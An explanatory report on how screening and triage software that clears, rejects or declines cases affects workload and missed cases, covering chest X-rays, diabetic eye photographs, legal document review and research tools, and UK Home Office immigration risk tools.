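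Radiologists miss abnormalities too. In the Danish study, their original reports had identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays, while the software flagged 99.1%. Radiologists would therefore have missed some of the abnormalities that software wrongly clears, as in Bernstein and colleagues' second step. Patients could also get results sooner. In Singapore, the software's turnaround time was on average nearly 14 hours shorter than the radiologists'.

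### The UK debate over removing the radiologist

In the UK, an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). The country has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. Nash and colleagues think software could report normal chest X-rays without a human in the short term, but only after changes to the law and much more testing. UK rules on medical radiation currently require a human to sign off every report. In the EU, software from Oxipit already has a CE mark for reporting normal chest X-rays without a human.

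Radiologists don't agree on what "normal" means, which is one obstacle to having software clear normal X-rays. An old scar or the expected result of an operation may be normal for one patient and a reason for concern in another. A looser definition lets the software clear more X-rays and saves more work, but it makes a "normal" report less informative. Some patients may also need more tests even when their X-ray is truly normal. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may still need a CT scan, but software that reads only the image has no information about the patient's smoking or symptoms.

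Software tuned to miss fewer than 1% of abnormal X-rays also sends many normal ones to radiologists. Nash and colleagues cite specificities of 28% to 67% at that level, so radiologists would still read between a third and nearly three-quarters of the normal X-rays.

Hospitals would spend some of the time saved on making the system safe. They could no longer find errors by comparing radiologists' reports, so Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays. To make up for the loss of easy cases, they propose more frequent breaks, a mixture of normal and abnormal X-rays, and special teaching lists for trainees. It is also unsettled who would be liable for a mistake.

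Patients may not want the change. In a survey by the Royal College of Radiologists, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% supported letting it work autonomously. Nash and colleagues want hospitals to label AI-generated reports and let patients opt out, though patients who opted out would have to wait for a radiologist.

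## Diabetic eye screening: software that cannot grade the image

When software cannot grade a photograph in diabetic eye screening, the image is often too poor for a person to read either, so the patient may have to return for another photograph or travel to an eye clinic. By contrast, a radiologist can usually read a breast or chest scan that the software does not clear.

The screening looks for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. It is a leading cause of blindness among working-age adults, and early treatment can prevent much of the harm. It often causes no symptoms at first, so people with diabetes need regular checks.

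### From photograph to referral

A nurse or technician photographs the back of each eye, often during an ordinary diabetes appointment, and software grades the photographs. If it finds more than mild disease, staff refer the patient to an ophthalmologist. Otherwise, the patient returns for the next routine screening.

Software may reject a photograph because it is dark, blurred or incomplete. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* lists older age, small pupils, cataracts and macular oedema among the causes. Diabetes can cause macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina, so diabetes itself can make a photograph ungradable.

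International guidelines require staff to refer an ungradable eye, as Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*. Most of these patients have no retinopathy. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first screening photographs were ungradable. At the next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some and 28.4% still had ungradable photographs. Among those whose photographs were gradable the second time, about one in seven had retinopathy.

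Eye drops that widen the pupils make a usable photograph more likely, but they take time to work and temporarily blur the patient's vision. They can also trigger a sudden, dangerous rise in eye pressure, though this happened to only two of 6,760 people in a Dutch study. An extra appointment also takes patients' time and money. In a Canadian comparison of screening methods reported by AJMC (2026), indirect costs to patients and caregivers made up most of the total cost.

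### The Karlsburg study

*Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) tested two grading systems on 1,716 patients at a specialist diabetes centre in Karlsburg, Germany. Staff photographed the patients' eyes without widening their pupils. Within a week, an ophthalmologist widened each patient's pupils and examined the eyes directly, so the researchers knew who had the disease even when the photographs had failed.

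One of the systems was IDx-DR, which in 2018 became the first autonomous system for this task approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. It gave a result for 1,145 patients, or 66.7%. Of the other 571, staff could not photograph 98 at all, and 35 lacked the full set of four photographs that IDx-DR requires. The software rejected the photographs of the remaining 438.

If the centre had referred everyone who had no result or a positive one, 900 patients (52%) would still have needed an ophthalmologist. Of these, 329 had a positive result and 571, nearly two-thirds, had no result.

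IDx-DR's sensitivity for more-than-mild disease was 90% among patients with a result and 53% among all patients. The counts below, calculated from the study's published rates, account for the difference.

| | Result from IDx-DR | No result | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,145 | 571 | 1,716 |
| Patients with more than mild disease | 183 | 130 | 313 |
| Of those, identified by IDx-DR | 165 | 0 | 165 |
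| Sensitivity | 90% | 0% | 53% |

The 53% figure counts every sick patient without a result as a miss, which would be right if the centre sent those patients home without follow-up. If it referred them all and they all attended, the ophthalmologist would find the 130 cases among them, and the sensitivity of the whole process would be 94%. It would still miss 18 patients, two of them with severe disease. But 441 of the patients without a result would have made the trip with mild disease or none.

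Actual performance therefore depends on attendance. If everyone with a positive result attended but only half of those without a result did, the process would find about 73% of patients with more than mild disease.

Patients without a result were also more likely to have more than mild disease (about 23%, compared with 16% of patients with a result). They included 56 of the 134 patients with severe disease. A clinic that gave ungradable cases low priority would delay care for a group at higher risk.

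An ophthalmologist could grade the same photographs for only 1,217 patients, or 71%. IDx-DR therefore seems to have rejected photographs mainly because of their poor quality, which Poschkamp and colleagues attribute to taking them without widening the pupils. Hiring more people to read the photographs would not have helped much.

Published accuracy figures often leave out patients whose images the software cannot grade. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* excluded 209 of 1,350 patients because of poor images before calculating IDx-DR's accuracy. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* compared IDx-DR with a competitor only on photographs that IDx-DR had already accepted, so it could not compare how the two systems handle poor ones.

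Karlsburg may be an unusually hard setting because its patients had lived with diabetes for an average of 17 years. In IDx-DR's original trial, about 8% of patients (73 of 892) lacked a full analysis.

### Scoring nearly every photograph

The other system in the Karlsburg study, RetCAD, scores disease severity from 0 to 5 for every patient who has a photograph. It still scores very poor photographs, but flags them and recommends referral. The researchers tried the manufacturer's referral threshold and a much lower one of their own, under which anyone who scores above 0.1 is referred.

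| | IDx-DR | RetCAD, manufacturer's threshold | RetCAD, lower threshold | Ophthalmologist reading photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a result | 1,145 | 1,618 | 1,618 | 1,217 |
| Sensitivity, patients with a result | 90% | 70% | 94% | 78% |
| Sensitivity, all patients | 53% | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Patients referred | 900 | 369 | 766 | 656 |
| Severe cases missed | 2 | 13 | 2 | 4 |

At the manufacturer's threshold, RetCAD would refer 531 fewer patients than IDx-DR but miss 11 more cases of severe disease, or one for every 48 appointments avoided. RetCAD has higher sensitivity among all patients, but that measure does not count it as a success when IDx-DR refers a patient with disease because it cannot grade the image. A clinic that chose RetCAD on that measure alone could leave more patients with severe disease untreated.

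The figure of 369 referrals is also probably too low. RetCAD flagged the photographs of 120 patients as very poor quality, but the published counts add up to 369 only if the clinic ignores those flags. Following RetCAD's advice could add as many as 120 referrals, though it might also catch some of the missed cases.

With the lower threshold, RetCAD missed as few severe cases as IDx-DR and referred 134 fewer patients. But Poschkamp and colleagues chose that threshold using the same patients they tested it on, so it may do worse on new patients. They warn that other populations may need a different threshold. The manufacturer provided the RetCAD analyses free of charge.

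### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Google's early experience in Thailand showed how ungradable images affect nurses and patients. *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program* describes the national programme there, which started in 2013 and is free to patients. Staff take one photograph of each eye without widening the pupils, and trained graders in each region decide whom to refer.

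For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used Google's grading system at 11 clinics. The photographs that nurses could take in clinics with limited resources often didn't meet the system's standards for image quality. Lighting varied from clinic to clinic. When the system rejected a photograph, the nurse had to try again or arrange a referral.

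In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) writes that disagreements over whether an image was gradable could frustrate clinicians. The study's original rules sent every patient with an ungradable image to an ophthalmologist. The researchers changed the rules so that eye specialists first reviewed the images and the patients' medical records. This spared some patients unnecessary travel, missed work and worry about a false alarm, and shifted part of the burden to specialists.

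A hospital in Navarre, Spain, has a similar arrangement. General practitioners assess the photographs with help from software and pass on any that are ungradable or show more than mild disease to an ophthalmologist, who reviews the images, the patient's history and blood sugar results before deciding whether the patient needs to come in. Pinto and colleagues designed the software to check for disease even in photographs it classifies as ungradable, because one visible haemorrhage can justify a referral when the rest of the image is too dark to read.

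Remote review of this kind can be accurate. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in which specialists reviewed only the positive and ungradable cases, with a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 98.2%. But 95.6% of its cases were gradable, so the specialists had far fewer ungradable photographs to review than they would have had at Karlsburg.

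*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) later tested Google's approach on a larger scale in the Thai programme, with 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system found 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease, while regional retina specialists found 84.8%, with almost the same specificity.

The sites referred 31.5% of patients, including people with ungradable images or poor vision as well as those with disease. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician reports that the system rejected 8% to 39% of images for poor quality. Retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so the study did not show how much specialist time the system could save. The study also excluded anyone whom staff could not photograph at all, which was almost 6% of patients at Karlsburg.

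Even a low rejection rate creates a lot of work in a large programme. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* reports that Google's system has screened more than 600,000 patients in Tamil Nadu. At that scale, each additional percentage point of patients with ungradable images means 6,000 more people need another photograph or an examination.

### Software that accepts poor photographs

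A system that rarely rejects photographs may be grading images that show too little of the retina, even if it seems easier to use. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial system on 343 patients at a community health centre in Punjab, India. The system classified 99.5% of their 686 eyes as gradable. Human graders rejected 50 eyes (7.3%), 21 of which had cataracts.

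The software rejected only four of those 50 eyes, so it graded 46 that people considered impossible to assess. If it wrongly reported no disease in one of them, the patient would have no reason to seek another examination. Rejecting all 50 would have meant more referrals, but the patients would have known they still needed a check.

The software also missed disease in eyes that people could grade. It found 79% of eyes with disease serious enough for referral but only 26.5% of those with macular oedema. Duggal and colleagues report a sensitivity of 99.6% for any retinopathy, but the software found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the human graders found it in 189. Even if all 124 were correct, the sensitivity would be only 66%. The published figures make sense if the paper swapped sensitivity and specificity, which would make the sensitivity 64.7%.

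Better conditions for taking photographs reduced the problem. Poor lighting and power problems had made 26% of images ungradable. The team set up darkened rooms where patients sat for at least two minutes so their pupils widened naturally. It also made the equipment easier to use and helped patients with transport. The share of gradable images rose to 95.6%.

Some software has no "ungradable" category. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an Italian system that labels every patient either "suspected" or "not suspected". It labelled 271 of 1,051 patients "suspected", including all 25 who had moderate disease, and usually gave poor images the same label. That is safer than clearing them, but it hides how many referrals come from poor images.

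The perfect score for moderate disease is also uncertain, because with only 25 cases the true sensitivity could be as low as 86%. The ophthalmologist who provided the correct answers graded the same photographs as the software and rejected none of them, so the study would have counted any disease not visible in the photographs as absent.

### Attendance after referral

Referring patients with ungradable images protects them only if they attend. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) combined six studies of attendance. Patients referred after AI screening were 1.89 times as likely to attend as those in the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03), a difference of about 24 percentage points.

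| Country and comparison group | Attended, AI group | Attended, comparison group | Patients with ungradable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, young people: everyone referred without screening | 64% | 22% | None |
| US, primary care: everyone referred without screening | 55% | 19% | Referred |
| US: human grading | 36% | 12% | Referred in one workflow |
| China: human grading | 78% | 58% | Excluded |
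| Thailand: human grading | 89% | 71% | Referred |
| Rwanda: human grading, advice given after 3 to 5 days | 52% | 40% | Excluded |

Leigh and colleagues rate the evidence as low certainty. In the first two US studies, the AI group included only people the screening had singled out, while the comparison group included everyone with diabetes, most of whom had less reason to go. Some programmes also phoned patients or sent reminders. For Thailand, the review gives the comparison figure as 71% in one place and 77% in another, where it describes the difference between the groups as not significant.

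The Rwandan trial is the most informative about why AI screening might help. Patients whom the AI identified as needing a referral were randomly assigned to hear its result immediately or to get referral advice three to five days later, after human grading. Immediate results raised attendance by about 12 percentage points, which was barely statistically significant. An earlier review, *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, also gives instant results as the most likely explanation for better attendance.

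That explanation may not apply to people with ungradable images, because they don't get a diagnosis on the spot. The Rwandan and Chinese studies excluded them, and the studies that referred them counted them together with patients who had disease. Someone who hears only that a photograph failed may feel less need to take a day off work for another examination. If so, attendance in this group is lower than the overall rates.

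*Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (2026) studied 3,745 patients at Johns Hopkins, where the AI pathway referred people after a positive result or no result. African American patients made up 64.9% of the 393 patients in the AI group and 44.4% of the 3,352 whom clinicians referred, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026). This suggests that AI screening could help a group that is less likely to get regular eye exams.

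But the release describes all 3,745 as patients who visited the eye institute, so these percentages do not show what share of referred patients attended. The Ophthalmologist's *AI boosts diabetic eye care access* cautions that the study was retrospective and covered a single health system. One of the researchers is a director of and investor in the company that makes IDx-DR.

Recorded attendance was much lower in Punjab, where only nine of the 64 patients referred by Duggal and colleagues' programme are known to have seen a doctor. The researchers report that five patients went to facilities without eye care. The team reached only 28 of the 64 by phone, so the true attendance rate could be anywhere from 14% to 70%. The most common reason for not going was the harvest, which 11 people mentioned.

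*Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Chauhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found a similar attendance rate among older people in Punjab, including some referred for ungradable images. Of 159 people referred, 23 attended (14.5%). Interviews pointed to limited knowledge of the disease, transport problems and cost as barriers, and the COVID-19 pandemic probably also lowered attendance. The two studies are not independent evidence, because both recruited at the same health centre in the same months.

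Attendance can matter more than the choice of software. At Karlsburg, IDx-DR missed two severe cases and would have led to referrals for the other 132. If 80% of those patients attended, 26 would go unexamined, 13 times as many as the software missed. RetCAD at the manufacturer's threshold would have led to referrals for 121 severe cases. But if its shorter queue raised attendance to 88%, ophthalmologists would see about 106 of them, the same number as with IDx-DR. The study did not test whether a shorter queue would raise attendance.

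Most economic studies of AI eye screening could not detect such an effect either. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* found that most of them assumed equal attendance with and without AI or left attendance out.

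## Legal work: document review, research tools and case sorting

In a lawsuit, the side that pays for document review and the side harmed by a missed document are opponents, unlike in medical screening, where the clinic that pays for review and the patient who would suffer from a missed disease want the same result. During discovery, a stage of a US lawsuit, each side can demand documents that bear on the dispute. A company that receives a demand has to search its own files, pay lawyers to read them and hand over whatever is relevant, including documents that could lose it the case.

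### How software discards documents

Technology-assisted review (TAR) reduces how much lawyers have to read. In the usual version, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from those labels and ranks the rest. The lawyers read the high-ranked documents and discard everything below a cut-off. As with software that clears normal X-rays, every error in the discarded group is a missed case, here a relevant document.

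Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the process finds. Lawyers can estimate how many it misses with an elusion test, which means reading a random sample of the discarded documents. The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents and discards half of them. Its lawyers read 3,000 of the discards and find 15 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.5%, so the company has missed about 2,500 relevant documents. If the lawyers found 47,500 relevant documents in the half they read, recall is 47,500 out of 50,000, or 95%. Fifteen is a small count, so the true number missed could be from about 1,400 to 4,100, which puts recall between 92% and 97%.

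If reading a document costs $1, discarding half of them saves the company $500,000. Finding each lost document would mean reading 200 discards, which would cost $200, compared with about $11 for each relevant document in the half that the lawyers read. The company has little reason to spend that money, because many of the lost documents would help its opponent. The opponent might pay $200 for a document that proves its case, but it doesn't know what is missing. US courts try to balance these interests through proportionality, weighing the burden of further review against the value of the documents that might be found.

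### A court-approved protocol

In July 2026, a federal court in California approved detailed rules that the two sides in *James v. Cerebras Systems* had negotiated for document review by generative AI. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), a party that uses AI to select documents must disclose the model, any earlier narrowing of the collection and every prompt. It must show the other side any change to a prompt within three business days. It must also list the kinds of document that the AI cannot handle, such as images or badly scanned pages, and explain how it will review them.

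The party must then sample the documents that the AI excluded, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points, which takes about 2,400 documents. Under the order, as quoted in Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts*, the elusion rate "shall not exceed 3%".

That limit can allow many relevant documents to be missed. In the example, an elusion rate of 3% would mean losing 15,000 relevant documents and would reduce recall to 76%. If only 2% of the collection were relevant, the company could discard every document and still pass. Such collections are common enough to matter. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) cites well-known tests on 569,034 emails in which 0.3% to 1.5% were relevant. An opponent worried about misses should therefore negotiate a minimum recall as well as a maximum elusion rate. The sample also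 covers only what the AI excluded, so it would not reveal relevant documents that a keyword search had removed earlier.

### When the opponent cannot see the error rate

The Cerebras rules exist because both sides accepted them. A week earlier, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, another judge in the same district had refused to force LinkedIn to make similar disclosures. According to *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026), LinkedIn narrowed its files with 25 search strings, then used a generative AI tool, Relativity aiR, to make the final decisions about relevance. People checked samples of those decisions.

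The plaintiffs, who subscribed to LinkedIn Premium, asked for elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people doing the checks. Judge Laurel Beeler refused because they had pointed only to the size of the collection, 204,444 documents, and had not identified a "specific deficiency" in what LinkedIn handed over. She also declined, because of the cost, to make LinkedIn run the tool on all its files without the keyword search. She did tell both sides to discuss the search strings.

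Under the ruling, the plaintiffs must show that documents are missing before they can see the results of an elusion test, which is the usual way to find out whether any are missing. They would need outside evidence, such as an email that a witness kept but LinkedIn did not produce.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) compares the decision to the 2012 ruling in *Da Silva Moore*, the first to approve TAR. But the order does not bind other courts, as ComplexDiscovery points out. Minerva26 (2026) asks why anyone would voluntarily accept obligations like those in *Cerebras*. As long as judges follow *Schulte*, a company with embarrassing error rates has good reason not to accept them.

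### How accurate is document review?

The most informative recent comparison used 45,004 documents from an archive of opioid litigation. Keeling and colleagues ran it for the law firm Redgrave and published the results in June 2026. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 and judged 73 relevant. The table shows how two review processes did on that sample, with counts calculated from the published rates. Precision is the share of selected documents that are relevant.

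| Process | Relevant documents selected | Irrelevant documents selected | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI (Relativity aiR) | 64 of 73 | 160 | 87.7% | 28.6% |
| Older machine learning, then lawyers | 47 of 73 | 73 | 64.4% | 39.2% |

Generative AI seems far better, but Cormack and Grossman, who reanalysed the data, argue that the comparison is unfair. The older process selected a document only if the software and a junior lawyer both considered it relevant, while the AI's selections went through with no second check. When they applied the same rule to both tools, most of the AI's advantage disappeared:

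| Who decides | Recall, generative AI | Recall, older machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| The software alone | 88% | 97% |
| The software and a lawyer | 59.5% | 64% |

The older tool reached 97% by selecting about three-quarters of the whole collection, so handing over everything it selected would be impractical. But the table shows that the lawyers lost most of the missing documents. They rejected 34% of those the expert considered relevant. If the lawyers in the million-document example did the same, overall recall would be about 63% instead of 95%. An elusion test would not reveal this, because it covers only the documents the software discarded.

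The older process also shows that a review can meet an elusion limit and still miss many relevant documents. Of the 880 documents in the sample that it did not select, 26 were relevant, or just under 3%. It would therefore have met the Cerebras limit despite missing more than a third of the relevant documents, if that limit covered everything excluded by the software or the lawyers.

The expert rejected 61% of the documents that the lawyers had marked as relevant, but neither was necessarily right, since reviewers can disagree about relevance without either being mistaken. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents both reviewers mark as relevant divided by the number at least one of them marks. In earlier studies, overlap between different professional reviewers was 16% to 35%. Even when the same expert judged the same documents twice, it was only 60% to 81%.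 A recall figure therefore depends heavily on who decides what counts as relevant.

Letting the AI decide alone also moves some of the reading to the opponent. The AI selected 17 more relevant documents than the older process did, and 87 more irrelevant ones. The opponent would receive about three and a half documents for each relevant one and would have to pay its own lawyers to sort them.

The producing side's costs are harder to establish. Relativity would not tell Cormack and Grossman how much its AI tool costs once a customer has used up the allowance in its subscription. They also found that the tool offered only two workable cut-offs, strict and liberal, so a company can't adjust it to the stakes of a case. An older method roughly matched the tool's results and needed lawyers to label only 2,000 documents. It ran in eight seconds on ordinary hardware after less than an hour of preparation.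 The older method is Cormack and Grossman's own, so an independent test of it would be more convincing.

All these figures come from one lawsuit and 73 relevant documents. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's recall runs from 78% to 94%. The opioid litigation was also so widely reported that a language model's training data may have included coverage of it, which could make the results better than they would be for an obscure dispute.

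*Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) reported larger gains on a related task, checking law firms' invoices for charges that break the client's billing rules. On individual charges, the best language models scored 81% on a measure that combines recall and precision, while the best group of people scored 43%. The cost fell from $4.27 an invoice to a few cents at most. The researchers work for Onit, which sells legal software. The incentives also differ from those in discovery, because a client has a reason to check carefully when it must pay for any overcharge it misses.

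### Research tools that decline

Lawyers also use AI to answer questions about the law. When a tool declines a question, the lawyer has to do the research. When it gives a false answer, the lawyer spends time finding the error. If nobody finds it, the client may lose an argument.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial products on 202 questions in the spring of 2024. The study appeared in a journal in 2025. Each product used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant legal documents and a language model writes an answer based on them. The researchers sorted the responses into three groups:

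- **Accurate:** correct, with sources that support it.
- **False:** wrong, or with a source that does not support the claim. The researchers call these hallucinations.
- **Incomplete:** a refusal, or a correct answer without sources for its main claims.

The last column of the table, calculated from the others, leaves out the incomplete responses.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | False | False share of complete answers |
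|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI gave by far the most incomplete responses, yet it gave false answers about as often as Lexis+ AI, and nearly half of its complete answers were false. A lawyer who switched to it from Lexis+ AI would have had about 89 more of the 202 questions to research, without avoiding any false answers.

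Magesh and colleagues attribute Ask Practical Law AI's many incomplete responses to its sources. It searched only a library of articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, while the other two products could also search cases and statutes. Because its abstentions often meant that the library lacked the answer, they give little reason to trust the answers it did provide.

The choice of product drew criticism because the first version of the study compared LexisNexis's general research tool with this narrower one from Thomson Reuters (LawSites, 2024). The researchers say Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to its general tool on Westlaw. The company provided access after they published, and the Westlaw tool gave false answers almost twice as often as the narrower one. A tool with a limited library should decline questions outside it, so the 62% may partly reflect good design,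 though that doesn't excuse the false answers.

False answers also take work to detect, because many cite real cases. In one response, Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided in *Robers v. United States*, and a lawyer would have to read the judgment to notice. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, so they contained more claims to check.

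Westlaw's tool also sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removed citations to cases marked as bad law but left in the sentences based on them. If so, it removed the citations that would have led a lawyer to the error.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, so the rates are not estimates for everyday use. Another grader agreed with the original grade on 85% of 48 sampled responses. The results also describe products as they were in 2024. LexisNexis had already released a new version by the time the researchers updated their paper.

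### Later evaluations

Later tools seem to decline less and do better, though the evidence is not directly comparable. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT in July 2025 on about 200 questions supplied by law firms. All four were 78% to 81% accurate when they responded. Their overall scores, which also covered sources and presentation, were 74% to 78%, compared with 69% for lawyers working without generative AI.

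Every product answered at least about 94% of the questions. Midpage failed most often, three times because of technical faults and eight times because it could not find the right documents. When ChatGPT could not find a judgment or law, it often said so and then answered from what it had learned in training. The graders sometimes gave these answers partial credit. Such an answer may help a lawyer who reads the warning, but the partial credit gives developers a reason to have their tools answer anyway.

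Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, which could have made the results look better. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that none of the market leaders took part. The evaluation therefore can't show whether the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products improved.

Systems built for research vary much more. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight of them on EU data-protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the reference material contradicted or did not support. These rates are rough. For the best system on the civil code, the paper gives 8.3% for answers with either kind of claim but 16.6% for answers with a contradicted claim, which is impossible if both figures count the same claims.

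### When the right case is missing

A research tool should decline to answer when it can't find a case that supports the lawyer's argument. Demir (2026) tested this in *Commit or Abstain?* with 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cited a case, and the model had to pick the cited case's holding (the legal point the court decided) from five options or answer "none of these". For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was correct.

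Six generative language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. Demir also tested four decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, wrongly picked a holding in 30% of the same passages. But it also abstained on 26% of the passages that did include the right holding, while every generative model abstained on fewer than 8%.

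When the right holding was missing, Jev made about 130 fewer wrong picks than Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the generative models. But it also made at least 660 more needless abstentions, or more than five for each wrong pick avoided. Counting only these errors, Jev is the better choice only if a wrong citation is more than five times as bad as an unnecessary lookup. That seems likely for a document going to court, but Demir knows of no measurement of the ratio. The fivefold threshold would change if the right holding were missing less often than in this test, where Demir set the rate at 31%.

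Combining models offers a compromise. When Demir accepted a generative model's answer only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell by half, but people had to review the answers that weren't accepted. The generative models were inexpensive and run with little or no reasoning, so stronger models might need less checking.

Wrong citations also create work for courts and opposing lawyers, who have to check the sources. Judges may then hold hearings on whether to punish the lawyer who filed them. Demir cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters that involved AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933, someone had cited a real source for a claim it did not support.

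### The UK visa streaming tool

Public bodies also use software to decide which cases need close attention. The UK's Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red. Euronews (2020) reports that it had been in use since at least 2015. According to Civil Service World, a person still examined every application afterwards. The tool influenced how much scrutiny each application received but did not decide the outcome, much as the software in the Swedish breast screening trial determined how many radiologists read a mammogram.

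The campaign groups that challenged the tool described green as a fast lane, amber as a slow lane and red as a full check, in a statement that Statewatch quotes. Nationality was one of the inputs, as the BBC reported. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), from the challengers' own barristers, states that applicants of "suspect" nationalities received higher risk scores. Officials then examined their applications more intensively and with more scepticism, and took longer to decide. Officials therefore saved time on green applications, while people rated red faced longer waits and more sceptical scrutiny.

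The challengers also argued that the tool reinforced its own bias, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. A high risk score for a nationality would lead to more refusals, and those refusals would raise the score. This could happen even if every nationality were equally likely to qualify. Suppose 10% of applicants from each of two countries do not qualify, and officials catch 90% of these among red applications but only half among green ones. If the tool rates everyone from the first country red and everyone from the second green, officials will refuse 9% of applicants from the first and 5% from the second. The first country will look almost twice as risky, which will seem to confirm the tool's ratings.

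The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, took the Home Office to court with help from the legal group Foxglove. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) summarises their case that the tool discriminated unlawfully and was irrational. On 3 August 2020, government lawyers replied that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. They promised to consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality, but wrote that the redesign did not mean the home secretary accepted the allegations.

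The Home Office stopped using the tool on 7 August and planned to finish the redesign by 30 October, according to Computer Weekly. No court ruled on the allegations because the Home Office withdrew the tool before a hearing. Most descriptions of how the tool worked come from the people who challenged it and give no error rates for any of the three colours. It is well established that the tool used nationality, but it is unclear how much this affected applicants.

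### The UK tool for suspected sham marriages

Since at least April 2019, the Home Office has also used a tool to look for sham marriages, which couples enter to get around immigration rules. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) reported that the tool covered couples in which one or both partners came from outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, or lacked the right immigration status or visa.

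The tool rates each couple green or red. Green means no investigation is warranted, and red means officials should investigate "to rule out or identify sham activity", a phrase quoted by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The tool is closer to hospital triage software than the visa tool was, because it clears some couples and passes the rest to a person.

After a red rating, the Home Office still has to prove on the balance of probabilities that the marriage is a sham, according to its own guidance. But a genuine couple has to go through the investigation first, and the charity's legal director described these investigations as invasive and unpleasant. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism says a red rating can also put a person's immigration status at risk and lead to legal action or deportation.

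Home Office documents show that the tool gives red ratings to couples of some nationalities, including Bulgarians, Greeks, Romanians and Albanians, much more often than to others. According to openDemocracy, the Public Law Project found that marriages involving an Albanian were almost twice as likely to be investigated as those involving a Bangladeshi, the nationality with the next highest rate.

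Different rates do not prove that the tool is unfair, just as unequal abstention between other groups does not prove unfairness. To judge fairness, the public would need to know how many genuine couples of each nationality the tool rated red. When a member of the public asked for a full analysis by nationality, the Home Office replied that it held no further information, according to a First-tier Tribunal decision.

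The tool uses eight criteria, including the couple's age difference and whether they have travelled together. The Home Office has refused to publish the full list, arguing that publishing it would make sham marriages harder to detect and deter. The concern is reasonable, because someone arranging a sham marriage could, for instance, choose partners of similar ages. But a genuine couple can't change their ages, and secrecy makes it harder for them to challenge a red rating.

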